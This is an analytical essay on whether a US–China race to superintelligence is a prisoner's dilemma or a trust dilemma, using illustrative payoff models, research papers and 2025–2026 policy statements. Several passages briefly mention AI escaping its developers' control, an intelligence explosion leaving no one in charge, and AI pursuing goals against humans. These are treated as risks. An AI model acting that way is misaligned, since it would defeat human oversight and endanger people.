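Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive strategic advantage may require a very large gap in AI capability, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing often assume that some level of AI will dominate anything weaker. If each level is one doubling and every doubling takes four months, a state would need a five-year lead. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, a four-month lead would become a gap of 15 doublings only in the last few days before month 20, by which point the formula probably no longer describes anything real. Nobody knows how large the gap has to be, and a much smaller one might be enough for a particular task such as breaking into a rival's computers.

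The leader must also turn its AI into usable force within the time it has. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories and thousands of small decisions about producing and using it. The process resembles the slow spread of electricity through armed forces. If each side's military production doubles once a year, a four-month lead gives the leader only 26 percent more output than its rival. To gain more, it needs much better designs, weapons that are mostly software, or robots that expand production much faster.

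A rival that expects to lose can intervene too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states would consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres if another state seemed about to dominate them. They admit that defences might improve and that it is uncertain which of these methods a state would dare to use. A government that attacked a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would risk the catastrophe it wanted to avoid.

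They also argue that an intelligence explosion might leave no one in control of the leading AI, in which case no state would hold a decisive advantage. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it doesn't make losing any more attractive, because the loser would be no safer from an uncontrolled AI than from a hostile government.

### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

Fearon thinks even a vast lead in AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To overcome such a deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them afterwards.

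A first strike has to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a state has 200 weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 13 percent, and on average two survive. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of retaliation. The attacker would not know these probabilities, because it could not test its plan under real conditions.

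A single cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once, so their failures would not be independent. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary. A state facing a near-perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory or deliver them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

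Critics can answer that such countermeasures take time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could help locate submarines and missiles, and how swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command centres. If these capabilities arrived within months, a defender might not have time to adapt. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are, though he considers a deliberate attempt unlikely. His argument is strong if the lead is a few months, because the attacker would also need time to build sensors and missiles, but weaker if the lead has become equivalent to decades of research.

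Under this argument, the winner could still gain a lot without dominating the world. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though some have nuclear allies. Fearon thinks better AI could help a state seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage add that a state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent may still attack first. Such a mistake does not increase how much the winner would actually gain.

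### What should change the estimate

For the winner to gain a decisive advantage, progress must accelerate, the lead must survive copying, the leader must keep control of its AI and turn it into force in time, and the rival's deterrent must fail. An analyst can estimate the chance of all five by multiplying their probabilities, assuming for each that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each probability is 50 percent, the chance of a decisive advantage is about 3 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent.

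The winner's expected advantage is larger than this chance alone implies, because an ordinary lead also has some value. If a decisive lead is worth 1 and an ordinary lead 0.1, the expected advantage is about 0.13 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. That difference is large enough to change which game the rivals are playing.

Some developments would justify a revision:

| Observation | Estimate of the prize | Reason |
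|---|---|---|
| Progress stays fast after developers stop adding staff and chips | Up | AI is sustaining its own progress |
| Successive doublings keep getting shorter over several years | Up | The same lead in months is worth more |
| AI improves quickly at code and mathematics but slowly at other work | Down | The acceleration is narrow |
| The leader withholds its best models and can protect them from foreign spies | Up | Followers have less to copy |
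| Rivals match major new methods within weeks | Down | The lead is too short to use |
| AI-designed weapons reach mass production within months | Up | The leader can use its lead in time |
| Developers repeatedly lose control of their most capable AI | Down | Winning brings less power and more danger |
| Exercises show that AI can track submarines and mobile missiles reliably | Up | Nuclear deterrents become more vulnerable |
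| Nuclear states add decoys and new means of delivery | Down | A disarming strike becomes harder |

The estimate should depend little on lines of code, who tops a public ranking each month, or officials' talk of victory, because all of these can change a great deal while the leader's advantage stays the same.

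## Deciding which game the rivals are playing

A common argument for racing is that if one side does not build superintelligence, the other will, and that would be worse. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. To know whether that holds for AI, a state has to judge what it would gain by winning, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how far its own restraint would help to prevent one.

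### One race, three possible games

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing superintelligence slowly enough to make it completely safe, so a state that pauses can still win. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a winner that paused never does.

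A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, whoever caused it. If *W* = 1, a loser gets nothing, and A's expected payoffs are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| A races | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

A lone racer, for example, wins safely 0.8 × 0.85 = 68 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 percent of the time. If B pauses, A gains by racing only if 0.68 − 0.12*C* is more than 0.5, which means *C* is below 1.5. If B races, A gains by racing too only if *C* is below 7.5. The same race can therefore be three different games:

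| *C* | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −0.18 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −1.08 | No dilemma: pausing is always best |

*C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, in units of the gap between winning and losing. People have disagreed widely about its value. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from a recent paper on AI strategy, implies that *C* is below zero. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so his *C* was very large.

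The two thresholds are far apart because pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe more when the rival also pauses. A's pause cuts the risk from 12 percent to zero if B pauses too, but only from 15 percent to 12 if B races, because B will probably win anyway.

The two thresholds are 2.5*W* − 1 and 8.5*W* − 1, so a smaller prize lowers both. At *W* = 0.5 they fall to 0.25 and 3.25. A government that puts *C* at 1 is in a prisoner's dilemma if the winner takes everything and in a trust dilemma if the loser keeps half. If *W* is below 0.4, a government never gains by racing alone, even if it puts *C* at zero.

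### When one state is ahead

The example simplifies the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of the seven belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues add two variables to *W* and *C*: the capability gap *Δ*, which is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, and technological uncertainty *σ*, which determines how much that lead matters. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning follows the formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with 1/*σ* as decisiveness. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a state's lead.

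Uncertainty favours restraint because it reduces what a state gains by racing. When *σ* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a state that races alone against an equal wins 68 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, and the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so *σ* measures uncertainty about which state will win.

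They call the possible results "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and this world includes the prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the trust dilemma. In Safe Harmony both pause. Subversion can occur only when one state is ahead: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Their formulas then give:

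| *C* | Frontrunner | Laggard | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Races | Races | Preemption |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races | Subversion |
| Above 3.6 | Pauses | Pauses | Safe Harmony |

In Subversion the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing. The frontrunner could lower that chance again by racing too, but that would raise the risk of catastrophe from about 6 percent to 15 percent. Trust matters most between rivals that are close to equal. With a lead this large, no value of *C* produces a trust dilemma, because the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does when *C* is above 1.4.

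The 15 percent risk is the weakest number in the model. Roussel and colleagues chose it after looking at several surveys of experts. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave outcomes that bad at least a 10 percent chance, and respondents to an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. None of the surveys measured how much more dangerous a state becomes when it races instead of pausing, which is the number the model needs.

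The choice makes a large difference. These are the thresholds in the race-or-pause example, with *W* = 1 and an 80 percent chance of winning for a lone racer:

| Risk if a racing state wins | Racing alone pays if *C* is below | Racing against a racer pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 2.5 |

A government that put *C* at 4 would face a prisoner's dilemma in the first row, face a trust dilemma in the second, and always pause in the third. These thresholds assume that a pause removes all danger. If a pausing winner still caused a catastrophe 5 percent of the time, the thresholds in the second row would rise to 2.6 and 11.8.

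Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. States choose only once, and the race ends when someone wins, although a loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and lose control of it. The model also treats each country as a single actor, but a governing party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

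### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the rivals face a trust dilemma, without estimating any payoffs. They accept what advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that, if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

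A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and reject all three. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. It might keep the project secret, but the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

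Better security does not solve the problem. If rivals can steal the project's results, the United States is helping to arm them, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

An AI able to defeat every other army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it did not escape, whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals. This would make a coup much easier, so democracy could end at home even if the project was meant to protect it from a foreign dictatorship.

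Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival still builds superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers any outcome of that as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. Holding back becomes safer if an agreement cuts the chance that China builds to below 10 percent, or if building also carries more than an 11 percent risk of an equally ruinous war, which raises the combined risk of building above 20 percent.

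Katzke and Futerman's argument needs more than a non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval, which they claim is enough to make both states prefer that nobody build superintelligence. In the race-or-pause example, a state with *W* = 1 and *C* = 1 knowingly accepts a 12 percent risk of catastrophe.

Their conclusion is much stronger if states want security rather than dominance. In the race-or-pause example, mutual restraint is worth only 0.5 because one state still wins in the end. Katzke and Futerman, however, have in mind an agreement under which neither state builds superintelligence. A state content with the world as it is might value such an agreement at 0.9 and would never break it to race alone, because racing alone yields at most 0.68. A state that wanted to dominate the world might value the agreement at 0.4 and would race alone as long as *C* was below 2.3.

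Katzke and Futerman argue more convincingly that the worse a race would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival to justify pausing. In the race-or-pause example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 73 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 26 percent when *C* is 4 and 2 percent when *C* is 7.

### The suicide region

David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy its AGI first. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each state, and *I* the cost of deployment. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are:

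Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *π* is 0.5, *I* is 1 and *D* is 10. Each state prefers to deploy before its rival if *V* is above 2, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". At *V* = 6, a state's expected payoff is −3 if it deploys first and −5 if its rival does. If *D* rises to 100, the payoffs fall to −48 and −50, so deploying first is still better by 2.

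Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a state that decides against a first strike normally survives. With the same numbers, a strike would be worthwhile only if its value were above 12, and this threshold would rise with the harm from nuclear war.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the argument more plainly. In its account, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but states would take that risk with AGI because they consider certain defeat worse. Tan's equations don't require states to see defeat this way. In the numerical example, a beaten state only misses the prize, while a disaster lowers its payoff by 10. The state still races because holding back would not make a disaster any less likely.

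### Why the models disagree

Tan compares going first with going second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose that mutual waiting is worth 0 to each state, and that if both try to deploy, each is first half the time. With the same *π*, *I* and *D* as before, his payoffs then produce the same three games as the race-or-pause example:

| *V* | Both wait | Deploy alone | Wait while the rival deploys | Both try to deploy | Game |
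|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5.5 | −5 | −5.25 | No dilemma: waiting is always best |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −4 | Trust dilemma |
| 14 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The suicide region, from 2 to 12, is a trust dilemma in which each state expects the other to race. Tan shows that the region grows as disasters become more harmful, and takes this as bad news. But the same change also widens the range in which two states that trusted each other would both wait. If *D* doubles to 20, a state that deploys alone at *V* = 14 expects a payoff of −4 instead of 1, and the prisoner's dilemma in the last row becomes a trust dilemma.

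Tan gives a similar explanation for why he disagrees with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. By his account, they found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He says that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he takes the rival's acceleration as given. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper (Root, 2026), also finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

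A state's chance of winning if it pauses alone also matters. In the race-or-pause example, a pausing state still beats a racing rival 20 percent of the time, so its pause prevents some catastrophes. If that chance falls to 10 percent, *C* must exceed 22 rather than 7.5 before a state will pause against a racing rival. If the chance is zero, no value of *C* is high enough, which is Tan's result. Even then, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium if *C* is above 2.3.

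The main assumptions differ as follows:

| | Roussel and colleagues | Katzke and Futerman | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's conduct | Depends on its payoffs | It holds back if it expects the same in return | It is already racing |
| Effect of holding back alone | Lowers the risk somewhat | Leaves the state at its rival's mercy | None on the risk |
| Result of mutual restraint | A slower, safe contest | No superintelligence | Not among the options compared |
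| Position of the loser | Varies with *W* | At the winner's mercy | Gets almost nothing |

Tan's model fits a late stage of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nothing can stop it. It is a poor guide to earlier decisions, when a state can still influence what its rival does. Katzke and Futerman's model fits those better, provided both governments would rather nobody built superintelligence than win the race.

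The models also differ on the effect of a serious but survivable AI accident. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, an accident could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma if it convinced governments that *C* was higher than they had thought. Tan expects an accident to change little unless governments then change the payoffs, for example by making the winner share the prize.

### Three costs of racing

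Rendall and colleagues do not build a formal model, but the three costs they attribute to racing affect the payoffs in different ways.

At most one state can win, and a state that starts a race may be overtaken. In the race-or-pause example, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 80 percent of the time. If its racing provokes the rival into racing too, its chance of winning falls to 50 percent and, with *W* = 1 and *C* = 4, its expected payoff falls from 0.20 to −0.18. A government that expects to race alone is therefore likely to overestimate its gain.

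Because AI is hard to count, two states could each believe they would win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Shorter decision times could tempt a state that was falling behind to automate its nuclear launches, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack an AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a cyberattack might fail, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other country, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces much of the world's supply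 of advanced chips.

A risk of war strengthens the case for mutual restraint, but it does little to stop a race that has already begun. Suppose the race-or-pause example includes a 5 percent chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe whenever at least one state races. With *W* = 1, a state now won't race alone if *C* is above 0.9, down from 1.5. Against a racing rival, it still pauses only if *C* is above 7.5, because it faces the same risk of war whether it races or pauses.

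A race could raise the risk of losing control of AI by leaving less time and money for safety research, making it harder for the rivals to work together on safety, and encouraging secrecy, which hinders public debate about the dangers. Aschenbrenner has argued that racing could reduce this risk, since a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the critical moment. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports him. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, a frontrunner that leads by 0.2 pauses against a racing rival once *C* exceeds 1.4, whereas two equal states do so only above 8.9. But the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, so only the frontrunner pauses when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

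Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes too much about how governments would behave. They say his argument requires China not to attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also requires the American government to want to use its lead to work on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims.

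### States act on what they believe

All these calculations use the payoffs as each government sees them. Suppose *W* is 1 and *C* is really 10, so both states would do best to pause whatever the other did. If A believes *C* is 1, it races. If B believes *C* is 4, it would pause if it expected A to pause, but it expects A to race, so it races too. The risk of catastrophe is then 15 percent. If B knew the true value of *C*, it would pause, but A would still race and the risk would be 12 percent.

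A government can also be too confident that its own AGI is safe. Tan shows that a state which thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth *D* times the difference in safety. With *D* = 10 and *I* = 1, a state that thinks its own AGI is 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 40 percent would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from going first. If both states believe this, at least one is wrong, but both will still hurry to deploy. This motive grows stronger the more a state fears a disaster.

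Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are moving in favour of restraint. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Twenty-eight countries then raised concerns about catastrophic risks in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

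This evidence shows that many people worry about AI, but it is weaker evidence about the leaders who would decide whether to race. It also concerns only *C*. A government that grows more worried about losing control can still race if it also grows more afraid of losing to a rival. In the race-or-pause example, each increase of 0.1 in the perceived winner's advantage adds 0.25 to the *C* needed to deter a lone racer and 0.85 to the *C* needed to make a state pause against a racing rival.

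Beliefs about the rival's intentions can change even faster than beliefs about the payoffs. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing to superintelligence, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. With *W* = 1 and *C* = 4, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 26 percent likely to pause too. If a few belligerent speeches cut that estimate from 30 to 20 percent, the state would race, even though the technology and the prize had not changed.

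## Checking whether the United States and China are racing, and for what

Two countries can race to superintelligence only if both are trying to build it first. Public statements are the easiest evidence to find, but leaders exaggerate and use words such as "race" and "superintelligence" loosely. An analyst should check what each government says against what it funds and does.

### What the American government says and does

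The clearest official call for a singularitarian race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation of a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a goal would give the race a finish line. But the largest AI item in the 2027 military budget request, the AI Arsenal, would fund general computing power, not a project to build AGI.

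The Trump administration called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. It has also promised "global AI dominance" and said it will "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. These phrases fit ordinary competition as well as a race to superintelligence, because a country could dominate the world market for chips and models without any AI crossing a decisive threshold.

President Trump's own statements make it sound more like a race for everything. When reporters asked him in September 2026 whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, he said he did not, but that he worried about losing to China. He put the American lead at about a year, according to Exame's *'Meu foco é vencer a China'* (2026). In the same month he said, without explaining what would count as winning, that whoever wins the AI race will win everything else too, according to Kommersant's *Трамп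 отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества*.

Trump's use of "superintelligence" is even less informative. On 22 September he announced that his administration would rename AI "super intelligence" (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). A week later he signed an order that gave regulators 60 days to define the term (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He meant AI in general, so the remark is no evidence that he has adopted a singularitarian goal.

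Trump has fairly consistently refused to slow down or share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said after his September summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "globalist regulation" of any kind (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). But the next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (*Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans would stay involved in military decisions.

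If a leader in the race-or-pause example saw no risk of catastrophe, their state would gain by racing whatever its rival did, however bad a catastrophe would be. It would also have nothing to gain from a mutual pause, because it would win half the time whether both states raced or both paused. Trump is not quite at this extreme, since he also says that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

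The US government has acted less consistently than its speeches suggest. UnHerd describes two camps among officials who think China must not reach superintelligence first. One wants to speed up American AI and the other wants to obstruct China's. Officials who worry more about AI itself tend to prefer obstruction. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models, which fits the second camp's strategy. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* reports that in December 2025 Trump approved selling Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. Selling them fits neither strategy, and neither do the government's staff cuts of early 2025, which targeted most federal employees working on AI.

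In the United States, companies have the clearest singularitarian goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that his company is turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The government wants to stay ahead of China but has not committed to a specific end goal.

### What Chinese plans aim for

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published the AI Plus plan. It calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). These are targets for an adoption contest, and China can meet them whatever the United States does, even with models a year behind the best.

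*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places this approach in a long Chinese tradition of using science to develop the economy and build the state. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to keep the Communist Party in control. That need gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear an AI that nobody can control, but it could also push them into a race if they came to believe that an American superintelligence would end Party rule.

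Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned of a more immediate danger, that fake news made with AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China's Spy Chief*. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with ties to Chinese intelligence, wrote in November 2026 that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) lists his proposals, which include a national AI system for detecting threats, less dependence on foreign technology and reserves of strategic materials. These proposals are consistent with a military race or domestic surveillance, and none requires China to reach superintelligence first.

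Xi has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A country that is behind has an interest in asking others to share, so these speeches are weak evidence of restraint. The models that Chinese developers release are better evidence. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. Giving away such a model helps spread Chinese AI, but it makes little sense if China plans to keep such AI to itself.

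### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

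The article shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is central to the singularitarian race, has reached the Party's main theoretical journal. However, it presents such an explosion as a danger, not a prize. In terms of the race-or-pause example, the article is evidence that some people in the Party think *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, is high. It gives much less evidence about *W*, the winner's advantage.

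China might race even if *C* were high. In the same example, with *W* = 1, a Chinese government that put *C* at 4 would prefer a mutual pause but would race if it were convinced the Americans were racing. The *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, so it is compatible with either racing or pausing.

### Did Western writers invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the strong version of the race story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In this version, China is racing the United States to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance.

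His argument is about China's aims and leaves open whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines*, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point make a lasting lead possible.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) is an example of the race story going beyond its evidence. The article warns that American economic and military dominance "will evaporate" if China gains a decisive advantage in AI. It supports this by describing Chinese talent, long-term investment and exports of driverless cars, drones, solar equipment and batteries. This evidence shows that China is a formidable industrial competitor, but not that its government is trying to build superintelligence first.

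Rendall and colleagues largely agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh and suggest a motive for exaggeration. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from competitive policies and know more about AI than the officials they advise. Groups in that position have exaggerated foreign threats before. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and Rendall and colleagues think some of the people who say there is a race probably believe it.

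Statements by Chinese company leaders now provide some evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. *The three main doctrines* lists Alibaba among established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, although in the headline it cites, Alibaba's chief executive names AGI as the primary objective. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chen Deli of DeepSeek said in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years.

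These statements show that some Chinese companies expect transformative AI and want to build it, but not that the companies or their government expect to dominate the world with it. A company may want self-improving AI just to make better products for less money. After reviewing such statements, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about lasting dominance is therefore better supported than any suggestion that only Americans talk about very advanced AI.

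China could also be racing in secret. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that it has a hidden superintelligence programme, and finds no trace of one. If half of such programmes would have left a trace by now, the chance falls to 18 percent. If only one in five would have, it falls to 26 percent. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence against a programme unless it would be hard to hide. A large programme probably would be hard to hide, because it would need big data centres and many of China's scarce advanced chips.

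Even a correct judgement about China's present aims could soon be out of date. The Chinese government might change its aims after a breakthrough at a Chinese laboratory, evidence of an intelligence explosion in the United States, or a crisis over Taiwan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is a reason not to assume China is racing today, but it cannot support a forecast for the next decade.

### How belief in a race can create one

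Chinese preparations for a contest to adopt AI look much like preparations for a race to superintelligence, since both require data centres, engineers and chips. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is racing, then learns that China has built three huge data centres at different times. The chance that China would build each one was 90 percent if it is racing and 60 percent if it only wants to spread AI through its industries. The official should now put the chance of a race at 27 percent.

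A second official has heard for years that only a country seeking superintelligence builds on this scale, and so puts the probability that an adopting China would build such a data centre at 30 percent instead of 60. After the same three data centres, this official thinks China is 75 percent likely to be racing. In the race-or-pause example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 4, a state should race once it considers its rival more than 74 percent likely to race, so the second official would recommend racing. China would then see genuine American preparations, and if it responded in kind, each government would be right to think the other was racing.

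Calls for caution can have the same effect. Dario Amodei has proposed that democracies slow down AI development, but also that they keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they can slow down without losing it. China's foreign ministry has condemned his approach as an attempt to contain the country's technology sector, according to Chiang Rai Times. Kommersant suggests that Beijing may see safety agreements as a way to lock in the American lead. Fu similarly accuses unnamed countries of cutting off supplies and using their technological superiority to hold back rivals.

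Rendall and colleagues present a self-fulfilling race only as a possibility. Chinese leaders have other reasons to invest in AI and to want independence from American suppliers, so an analyst cannot attribute every Chinese response to American rhetoric. The clearest evidence of a self-fulfilling race would be if China decided to pursue superintelligence and its officials justified the decision by citing an American programme.

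### The race as an argument against regulation

The idea of a race with China has already affected debates within the United States. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The ban did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats the ban as the high point of a wider belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win.

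Abiri finds the same argument in submissions to the US government from March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. In November 2025, Trump said overregulation by the states could let China win and asked for a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US in AI* (2025). These examples show that companies and politicians use the race as a reason for lighter rules, but not that the reason is insincere or that a particular rule failed because of it.

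According to Abiri, the argument assumes that deregulation brings a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that the extra speed improves national security. Abiri rejects the first assumption because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also rejects the argument, but thinks the United States is much further from losing than many people in Washington believe, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has consistently placed Chinese models months behind.

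If Abiri is right that leads disappear quickly, the United States cannot gain a lasting one by dropping its rules. A defender of deregulation could reply that any delay might then lose the country first place. If Qian is right, however, the United States has time for some delay.

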